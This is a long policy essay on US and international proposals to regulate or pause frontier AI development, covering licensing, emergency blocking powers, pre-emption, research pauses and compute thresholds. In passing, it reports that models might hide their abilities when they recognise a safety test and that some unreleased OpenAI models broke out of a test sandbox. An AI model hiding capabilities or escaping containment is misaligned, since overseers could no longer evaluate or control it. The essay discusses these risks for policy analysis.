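A duty of care usually leads to a court case after the harm, whereas a power to block lets the government act before it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which also covers development and internal use, shows how this might work. If the Secretary of Commerce made a preliminary finding that Heron presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too close. The company could then request a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. A decision would be due within 30 days of the request.

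Courts could review a final order, but they could review a provisional one only on constitutional claims. Violating either order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained largely on Heron's outputs, so the company could not escape it by using Heron to train a replacement.

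The bill would also bar all federal officials, including the President, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This matters because the US government has already intervened after a release, when it stopped non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model, as Ritchie describes.

Anthropic has proposed a weaker power. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary stop Heron first and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's bill would better protect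 the developer from a mistaken order, but Heron might stay in use while the government prepared its case.

### How other industries license dangerous products

A licensing system keeps a product off the market until the regulator gives permission, whereas a blocking power requires the government to notice a danger and act. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call licensing of this kind "approval regulation" and compare three American agencies that practise it, which intervene at different stages. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence.

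The Food and Drug Administration leaves drug discovery largely to companies. It first steps in before a company tests a drug on people, then reviews the results before the drug is sold and watches for side effects afterwards. If a regulator treated Heron the same way, its developer could train it without permission but would need approval for a limited trial and again for general release.

An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before its test flights. Anderljung and Korinek point out that these flights are research but still create risks. Heron's developer might likewise need permission to run hazardous tests or give the model access to company servers. The FAA also approves an aircraft's design and, separately, the factory that will produce copies. Factory approval is a weaker parallel because it would have little purpose for an AI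 model, which a computer can copy perfectly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission steps in earliest. A company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it, and the design must include features that prevent accidents. Under similar rules, Heron would need one approval before the full training run and another before anyone used the model. Mark and Scher suggest that the required features could include keeping a model off outside networks and preventing its weights from leaving the company.

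The best comparison depends on when a model becomes dangerous. If Heron can do harm only once customers have it, a licence for release is enough. Anderljung and Korinek thought such a licence might be inadequate, because thieves could steal a model before release and because companies use models internally before releasing them. A company might also keep a model private and sell the inventions it produces. For these cases they considered a licence for development, which could require secure storage and a risk assessment before each training run. The United States already has a comparable system for laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens, which must register, obey security rules and accept inspections even if they never sell anything.

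A regulator's mistakes also do the most harm under licensing, because delaying a safe and useful model keeps it from everyone. Anderljung and Korinek would therefore reserve licensing for activities where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and milder rules appear inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified.

Mark and Scher argue that a licensing scheme with fair procedures would probably survive a challenge in American courts, and that the constitutional right to free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think Congress would have to pass a new statute before licensing could begin.

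The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to licensing. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. Representative Ro Khanna has called for new models to be certified, according to Gold. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would go beyond licensing and ban superintelligence.

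None of the measures in the table below would require a licence for each new model.

| Measure | Strongest instruments | Stages it reaches | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary safety teams and outside audits | Companies' internal controls | Signed in September; auditors due by 31 December |
| SB 53 (California) | Disclosure | Training, internal use and release | In force since January 2026 |
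| RAISE Act (New York) | Disclosure and registration | Training, internal use and release | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Required testing and risk reduction; power to restrict or withdraw | Mainly supply on the EU market; coverage of internal use unsettled | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Disclosure and licensed outside audits | Internal use and release | Discussion draft from June; the FRONTIER Act took over its frontier rules |
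| SB 1047 (California) | Duty of care, audits and shutdown capability | Before training, internal use and release | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation; blocking through a court | Chiefly release, on the reported terms | Not introduced as of October, when Anthropic promised revisions |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure, outside audits and emergency orders | Training, internal use and release | In House committee at last report, in September |
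| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | Duty of care; power to block | Design and release | Under negotiation at last report, in September; no public text then |

Federal bills have moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

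### Dividing power between Congress and the states

The June draft of the Great American AI Act used the boundary between development and use to decide which government could make the rules. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them keep laws on use and deployment. Colorado could still have made an employer explain why its hiring tool rejected someone, while California would have been unable to enforce its own rules on how Heron's developer plans for catastrophic risk.

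This division is practical because a company trains Heron once and offers it in every state, so conflicting state rules on training would be hard to obey, whereas an employer can follow the hiring law of the state where it recruits. The boundary is less clear. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office listed the California laws that would lose their force. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which plainly concerns development. Another provision, on watermarks in AI-generated content, could just as well count as a rule on deployment, because the watermark appears in what a released system produces.

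The same document described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", which the draft did not distinguish from pre-emption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that Congress would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and leave states unable to respond to new harms. The draft's federal rules on safety frameworks and incident reports would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. States would therefore have regained their powers at about the time those federal duties lapsed, but could not have filled any gaps before then.

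The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, welcomed this in a statement published by Capitol Releases. However, the new clause has no expiry date. It would rule out state rules on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, as well as a state licence for release based on catastrophic risk. Its list of subjects does not include liability, so a state could arguably still adopt a duty of care like the one in SB 1047.

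The incident-reporting part is broader than its heading suggests. It covers safety or security incidents involving "an AI model", and the bill defines an AI developer as anyone who builds or trains a model, however small. Read literally, it could stop a state from requiring the hiring tool's vendor to report a security breach, even though the vendor is too small to have a federal duty to report it.

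### Whether regulators and tests can do the job

Opponents argue that officials know too little about AI to supervise the companies building it. Anderljung and Korinek share the worry, since a regulator that depends on companies for information may end up serving their interests. They recommend hiring technical experts, consulting independent ones and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry.

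The British government has built some of this expertise in its AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models for dangerous abilities and had access to Mythos. But the institute relies on companies' cooperation and can't order them to fix anything.

Some people fear that companies would share less with the institute if a regulator could use the information against them. Ritchie proposes keeping the two bodies separate and limiting what they tell each other, as Britain does in financial services. This might preserve the companies' trust, but the regulator would then need its own testers or a legal right to the companies' results.

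The FRONTIER Act would give most of the technical work to private assessors. Officials would still have to decide whether every element of an assessor's plan was adequate, so the government would need fewer experts, but they would have to be just as knowledgeable. The government would also have to work quickly, because the bill allows 180 days for the rules on licensing assessors. Mark and Scher regard slow agency procedures as the largest obstacle to approval regulation.

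Even expert testers will miss some dangers. Anderljung and Korinek acknowledge that nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do, and that a model may behave differently in tests than in real use. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that some abilities are discovered only after a million people have used a model.

A good test result therefore can't prove that Heron is safe. Testers can still find a particular dangerous ability, which is enough reason to require the tests but not to rely on them alone.

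If the company offers Heron as an online service, it can still limit the damage from a danger that the risk assessment missed. It can start with a small group of customers, and Anderljung and Korinek suggest repeating a shorter assessment about every three months. A good result is a weaker reason to publish the weights, because the company can't recall them.

The FRONTIER Act deals only partly with dangers that emerge after release. It requires developers to report again after a significant change to a released model, but this duty would not apply if users discovered a new way of prompting Heron that unlocked a dangerous skill, because the company would not have changed the model. An outside assessor would still review the largest developers' risks. A developer in the lowest tier would have to report a critical safety incident but would not have to retest the model before one occurred.

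## The case for restricting frontier research itself

SB 53, the EU's AI Act and most of the federal bills let Heron's developer finish building the model before anyone decides whether it is too dangerous. Advocates of restricting frontier research think that decision comes too late. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training may give Heron a dangerous ability before anyone has tested for it. If Heron then helps to design its successor, the next model may be more capable and less well understood.
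2. Keeping Heron off the market does not remove the danger. Thieves can copy the weights, and the company's own staff can use the model.
3. A rule that begins at release therefore applies only after these dangers exist.
4. To prevent them, the law has to limit the training or the research that would produce such a model.

David Janků made an early version of this argument in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. He added that developers might deliberately build a dangerous model to improve their safety methods, much as some virologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. A capable model might also recognise a safety test and hide what it can do. An AI agent that keeps learning after release has no finished version for a regulator to test.

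These points justify measures short of a ban. If theft is the problem, the law can require better security, and SB 53 already makes large developers review the risks of internal use. Anyone who concludes that research should stop or slow down must also believe that nobody yet knows how to control such a model, or that progress will soon be too fast for people to check. Senator Sanders takes the first view. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products.

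In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares the race to superintelligence to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver can't see the edge, so it is sensible to brake early. Supporters of release rules can accept the comparison and answer that tests show roughly where the edge is. They disagree with Scher mainly about how much tests can reveal.

### Anthropic's paper on AI that builds itself

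By 2026 the argument centred on automated AI research, in which AI systems design, build and test new ones. On 4 June Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published data on how much of the company's research Claude was doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible end point, recursive self-improvement, at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company wrote that this had not happened and might never happen, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

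In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard Anthropic exercise, Claude must make a small training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

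In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents work on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

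Claude was less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments when a colleague had chosen the wrong next step, and asked Claude models to suggest a better one. A separate Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the colleague's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the colleague had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

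There is therefore strong evidence that AI speeds up research directed by people, but much weaker evidence that it can direct research itself. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, so research could accelerate even if Claude never learns to choose the best problems. It thinks this is the most likely future. In a more extreme scenario, models build their successors unaided, and the rare faults in today's models become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

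Anthropic wants the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It attaches these conditions:

- several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, must agree to stop under the same conditions;
- each must be able to verify that the others have stopped;
- the agreement must specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did too and systems existed to verify compliance. It could pause alone immediately, but it thinks this would mainly change which company leads.

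Critics doubted Anthropic's sincerity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher quoted by Outlook Business, accused the company of promoting an option it did not plan to take.

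We cannot judge whether a company's data are right from its motives. The critics' objection to the conditions is stronger, because Anthropic gives up nothing until someone builds a verification system that does not yet exist. Anthropic also does not specify what should trigger a pause, which a legislator would have to decide first.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing companies made a similar request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

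In an open letter, frontier lab employees warn that automated research might make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They write that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The full text appears in thezvi's newsletter, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

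The letter asks for a way to slow AI development but does not yet call for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worried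 that the new powers might grow too large.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the letter was too weak and wanted it to mention an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". As thezvi observes, the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures.

The letter is good evidence that senior people at rival companies take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of what the average employee thinks. By one count that thezvi reproduces, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's. Supporters of a ban also cannot count all the signatories as allies, although some AI company employees have separately endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

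### Four proposals

Proposals to restrict research differ in what they would stop, for how long, and whose agreement they need.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all work on advanced AI | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until a new department has staff and rules | The US government |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and AI research | No fixed end | As many countries as possible, with measures against those that refuse |
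| AI Futures Project's plan | A rapid advance to superintelligence | Until 2040 | The major powers, above all the United States and China |
| Institute for Progress's targeted pacing | Only the automated research that poses severe risks | Temporarily, and only if the risks appear | The US government for the preparations; other countries if cooperation proves possible |

#### The Sanders–Casar bill

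The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause work on advanced AI, which covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the pause would cover Heron and many weaker models.

The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Heron's developer would then need a charter from the department to keep building or selling advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a new model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

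The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. It is unclear whether a court could apply these terms. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty".

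The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office noted in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each pledged to stop or pause development if a model became too capable for their safeguards. Some in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar responds that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take.

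Because the pause has no end date, its length would depend on politics. Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to fund the department, while an administration that disliked the law could end it quickly by hiring staff and writing weak rules. Neither is likely to happen soon, because the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants action on superintelligence, did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

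#### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues at MIRI believe that superintelligence built in any country would threaten people worldwide, so they consider a ban in one country inadequate. Their draft treaty has 16 articles and would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

The treaty would ban training runs above a compute threshold and have the agency monitor medium-sized ones. Countries would move their AI chips into facilities the agency could monitor. This rule would cover clusters equivalent to at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000 in 2025, so it would not affect ordinary gaming computers. A country that suspected another of hiding a data centre could request an inspection.

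The treaty would also ban AI research. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms, so if the treaty banned only large training runs, researchers could still find ways to train more capable models with smaller ones. Heron's developer could keep serving customers and run small experiments, but it could not look for a better way to train Heron's successor.

Scher admits that the research ban would be hard to verify and is a weak point of the plan. He calls the idea "only a little crazy", since governments already forbid some kinds of research. The plan lets people keep running existing models because he judged, in August 2025, that nobody had yet trained a dangerous one. If someone has, he says, the treaty must set its limits elsewhere and might have to restrict the use of existing models.

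Many people outside MIRI support a prohibition of some kind. AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence. Signing this short statement does not commit them to supporting inspections or a ban on research.

#### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*, though it does not think people can prevent it forever. Under its plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would then develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

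Heron's developer could therefore continue its research, but it would have to work more slowly and in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, wants companies to disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. The plan needs two rival governments to cooperate for well over a decade. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that their audience may not listen, but say they would still rather recommend what they think is right.

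#### Targeted pacing

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose the narrowest restriction. They would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power to bringing existing AI into wider use and making further automation safer.

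For example, the developer might have to stop Heron from designing new training methods by itself. The developer's engineers could still use Heron to find and patch flaws in widely used software, or to build specialised tools for biologists.

Fist and Khan would not impose any of this yet. They want the government to prepare now by requiring transparency about automated research, hiring experts and investing in ways to verify what other countries are doing. They also want to extend America's lead, to give it more time to manage the risks. This last aim is in tension with the others, because a company could extend the lead by doing the research that pacing is meant to limit.

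Targeted pacing suits people who think the danger lies in the speed of research and that warning signs will appear in time. People who believe no safety test could ever justify building superintelligence will find it far too weak. The four groups could still agree on much of the preparation, because any pause requires officials who can see what companies are doing.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice stopped research because the experiments themselves might be dangerous. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that inserted DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had been harmed, but a modified microbe might escape and spread.

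In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safety rules matched to the risk. For some experiments, laboratories would use weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside the lab. The most hazardous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

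In both the employees' letter and Berg's, the people doing the work warned of a danger that was still largely hypothetical. But Berg's group asked for an immediate halt to a few specific experiments, and scientists took only about seven months to agree on rules for resuming them. Those scientists also had a practical way to contain the danger, whereas AI researchers have no equally trusted way to contain a model. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing them.

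The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities. In 2011 scientists made a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and in 2014 several accidents at American government laboratories came to light. That October the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

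The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later allowed ten to continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and instead required a special review of the riskiest proposals before funding them.

This is the closer parallel to a restriction on AI research. The virus could be dangerous as soon as a laboratory made it, so a rule covering only its later use would have come too late. Officials also had to judge an experiment by what it was likely to produce, as a regulator of automated AI research would. The resulting exemptions show how hard it was to separate useful work from dangerous work.

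In both cases, however, the government relied mainly on public funding. Scientists who wanted grants had to follow the rules, but the 2014 pause did not bind private or foreign laboratories that took none of that money. Heron's developer needs no grant, so stopping it would take a criminal law or a treaty. The company also stands to earn far more from its research than molecular biologists did in 1974. The two pauses are therefore good evidence that a field can stop briefly to write rules, but little evidence about whether a government can hold back a rich industry for years.

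### Lost medical and economic benefits

Each year of delay in developing better AI could also delay the cures and cheaper goods it might produce. Fist and Khan call slowing AI development a "drastic step" for this reason.

Advocates of restriction reply that most of these benefits do not depend on continuous progress at the frontier. Casar stresses that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. Anthropic expects major changes even if models never improve again, because businesses are still learning to use the ones they have. For example, Mythos found software flaws faster than people could repair them. A better model can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, so some of the delay in finding cures would remain whatever happened to AI research.

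That is a fair answer for a short or narrow pause. A long one would sacrifice real benefits, and whether it is justified depends on how large the danger is. Suppose that advanced AI would bring benefits of equal value in each of the next 100 years. A one-year delay would lose about 1% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to cut that chance by more than ten points.

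Soares says experts are divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. By this calculation, even a perfectly effective pause would be worth a delay of only about two years if the chance is 2%, but decades if it is 90%. The calculation leaves out the deaths of people who could not wait for a delayed cure, which count against a pause, and the value of everything people already have and might lose, which counts in favour of one.

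How a government imposes the pause also matters. Fist and Khan criticise a proposed ban on AI data centres because it would slow both dangerous research and useful applications. They argue that moving engineers from automated research to medicine or software security could even speed up innovation elsewhere. This is plausible, but a specialist in training frontier models may be much less productive at designing drugs, and a company may prefer to wait for the pause to end.

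### A sudden jump when a pause ends

Some opponents fear that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ended. While the law forbids large training runs, manufacturers can keep making chips and researchers can keep improving their methods. If the computing power a company can afford doubles every year, it could afford eight times as much after a three-year pause. Its next model might then be far more capable than any before it. Without the pause, the public would have seen several intermediate models and had time to adjust to each.

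The objection most weakens the case for a pause that restricts only training and ends all at once. MIRI's treaty would also restrict research and track new chips from the factory. The AI Futures Project's proposal would avoid a sudden restart by letting companies advance slowly throughout. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the developer would need an approved plan before its next big model, and the department could refuse a plan for too large a jump. But the sponsors' summary mentions no limit on buying chips, so pressure to approve a large jump would grow as the pause went on.

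A jump may also be less dangerous if people have used the time well. One commentator quoted by thezvi used to think pausing was pointless, because a year's delay in the days of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers, and now thinks six extra months might be decisive. On this view, a late pause is more useful than an early one if it lets safety researchers keep using the most capable models. A complete ban on AI research could remove that advantage.

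Opponents can fairly object that a pause with a fixed end might expire before the safety problems are solved, which would allow the danger it was meant to prevent. But if the pause lasts until those problems are solved, it might never end. Anthropic is right that an agreement has to specify in advance what would lift the pause, but the company has not proposed what that should be.

### Power for whoever holds the best unreleased model

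A pause on new training runs would leave Heron with its developer. If the pause began before Heron was released, and the government also delayed its release, the developer would have sole use of the world's best model throughout the pause. It could use that advantage to attack rivals' computers, influence public opinion or make a great deal of money.

Fist and Khan see such a concentration of power as a danger of automated research itself. If research accelerates, a company that keeps a new model to itself for months could get much further ahead of everyone else. They cite the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala, as an example of what a powerful company may do. They call the concern speculative for AI.

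Jeremy Howard, the Answer.AI co-founder who opposed SB 1047, offered a counterproposal in June 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduces. He proposed that the company with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier AI research, but that everyone else should have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition" and that nobody would gain a dangerous advantage. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for frontier research while obstructing others who tried to do the same.

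Howard meant the proposal as a challenge to companies that say they favour a slowdown. He does not want to slow AI down himself, and would rather open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible. The challenge is effective because the leading company could restrict itself as he proposes without waiting for a treaty.

Howard's rule would stop one company from getting far ahead, but it might not slow research, because companies could still advance the frontier by taking turns. Suppose that Heron ranks first and its developer stops using it for research. A rival with access to Heron could use it to build a better model, Osprey. The rival would then have to share Osprey with Heron's developer, which could use it to retake the lead.

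Giving everyone else access would also mean releasing Heron even if it could help someone build a biological weapon. Howard's rule would then conflict with a safety test before release. A government could reduce the conflict by sharing the model only with vetted companies and researchers, but it would have to decide who deserved access, and those left out would still be at a disadvantage.

The AI Futures Project would spread power differently, by keeping several companies in several countries near the frontier and making their research public while they guard the weights. Outsiders could then see what Heron's developer was doing with the model but could not run it. The Sanders–Casar bill relies on a federal department that would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. That would weaken the company's advantage, but it would give the government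 great power over a technology that officials might want for themselves. A pause that leaves Heron running inside the company needs rules on how the company may use it and an outsider to check that the company obeys them.

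## Can a law define the development it restricts?

Before Heron's developer can obey a limit on research, its lawyers have to tell its engineers which work the limit covers. The heavier the penalty, the more exact the wording must be. A mistake in a definition used only to determine who files a report means some paperwork for a company, but when the penalty is prison, a vague phrase can stop harmless work or let a dangerous project continue.

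### Counting operations

Most laws on frontier models use training compute, because a company can calculate it before training starts. Take a language model called Kestrel, which has 400 billion parameters (another name for its weights). Its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software divides text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is roughly:

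6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Kestrel is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. It is well below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. With the same number of parameters, it would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The Sanders–Casar pause, also an American proposal, starts at 10^25 and would cover Kestrel.

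A regulator can check the company's figure against the hardware the company used. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 16,000 chips need about 65 days to train Kestrel. A company would struggle to hide a project of that size or claim it crossed the threshold by accident.

No research has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 training operations. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, most supporters of SB 1047 treated the number as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often relies on such proxies, but they object that training compute has become a worse proxy for what a model can do.

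### More ability from the same training compute

In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released early versions of its o1 model. Much of o1's ability came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the approaches that succeed, rather than from the large increase in size over GPT-4 that many people had expected. Through this training, o1 learned to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. Within months, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

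Developers once used only about 1% of training compute for the stages after a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated the share at 10–20%. If Kestrel's developer added reinforcement learning until it made up 20% of the total, the total would rise only to 4.5 × 10^25 operations. Kestrel might become much better at mathematics and programming without any change in its status under American law.

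The threshold does not count the computing done when a model is used. Kestrel needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. If it reasons for 20,000 tokens instead of 500, it uses about 40 times as much computing on the answer and will often solve harder problems, but its training compute does not change. A company could also divide a task among a hundred small models, each far below the threshold.

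Even the count of training operations is open to dispute. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts. They also have to decide whether to count the operations another model uses to write training text. A model with a trillion parameters uses about 10^25 operations to write five trillion tokens, which would put a developer that has already used 9.5 × 10^25 over the American threshold. If a model keeps learning after release, counting every later operation would eventually bring any popular model under the law.

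Automated research makes the accounting even harder. Heron might discover an efficient design that lets its developer train a powerful model with little computing power. Legislators would have to decide whether the law covers the new model because Heron invented the design, and whether it still would if people contributed half the ideas. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but states may answer them differently, and companies may arrange their training to stay just below the law's threshold.

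As computing gets cheaper, a regulator could raise a compute threshold to exempt ordinary models, but small models with dangerous abilities would still fall below it. A threshold is still a reasonable way to decide who must file reports, since mistakes do little harm and a regulator can correct them. It is a poor boundary for a permanent ban, because researchers could obey the ban and keep making progress with more efficient methods.

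### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

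Once the law covers the company, it can also deal with dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its security systems. Two models may also be dangerous only when used together, for example if a skilled AI agent contains no secret information about pathogens but can query a weaker model that does.

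Under this approach, the law still has to define which spending counts. The sample wording counts spending on work aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical person, or better. An auditor would have to decide whether a chip purchase or an engineer's salary was for that work. This is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, but a company near the limit would have a reason to record some costs elsewhere.

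After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) distinguish thresholds based on the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's abilities and its real-world effects. They call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They advise lawmakers to decide a rule's purpose before choosing its trigger, and to make it possible to change both the number that sets the threshold and the measure it applies to when that measure stops working.

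Two invented companies show how much the choice matters. The first, Finch, has 40 employees and spends $60 million a year. It discovers a training method that produces a model as capable as Heron with a twentieth of the computing. The second spends $3 billion a year on general-purpose models but lags behind the frontier. Its best model, Kestrel, has no dangerous abilities.

| Basis of the threshold | Example | Earliest point at which it works | Finch | Kestrel's developer |
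|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Before research begins | Not covered | Covered |
| Cost | More than 10^26 operations in training | When the company plans the training run | Not covered, if Heron took less than 2 × 10^27 | Not covered |
| Model | Dangerous score on a test of biological skills | Once there is a model to test | Covered, if the test finds the skill | Not covered |
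| Effects | More than 10 million users | After release | Covered only if its model becomes popular | Covered if Kestrel is popular |

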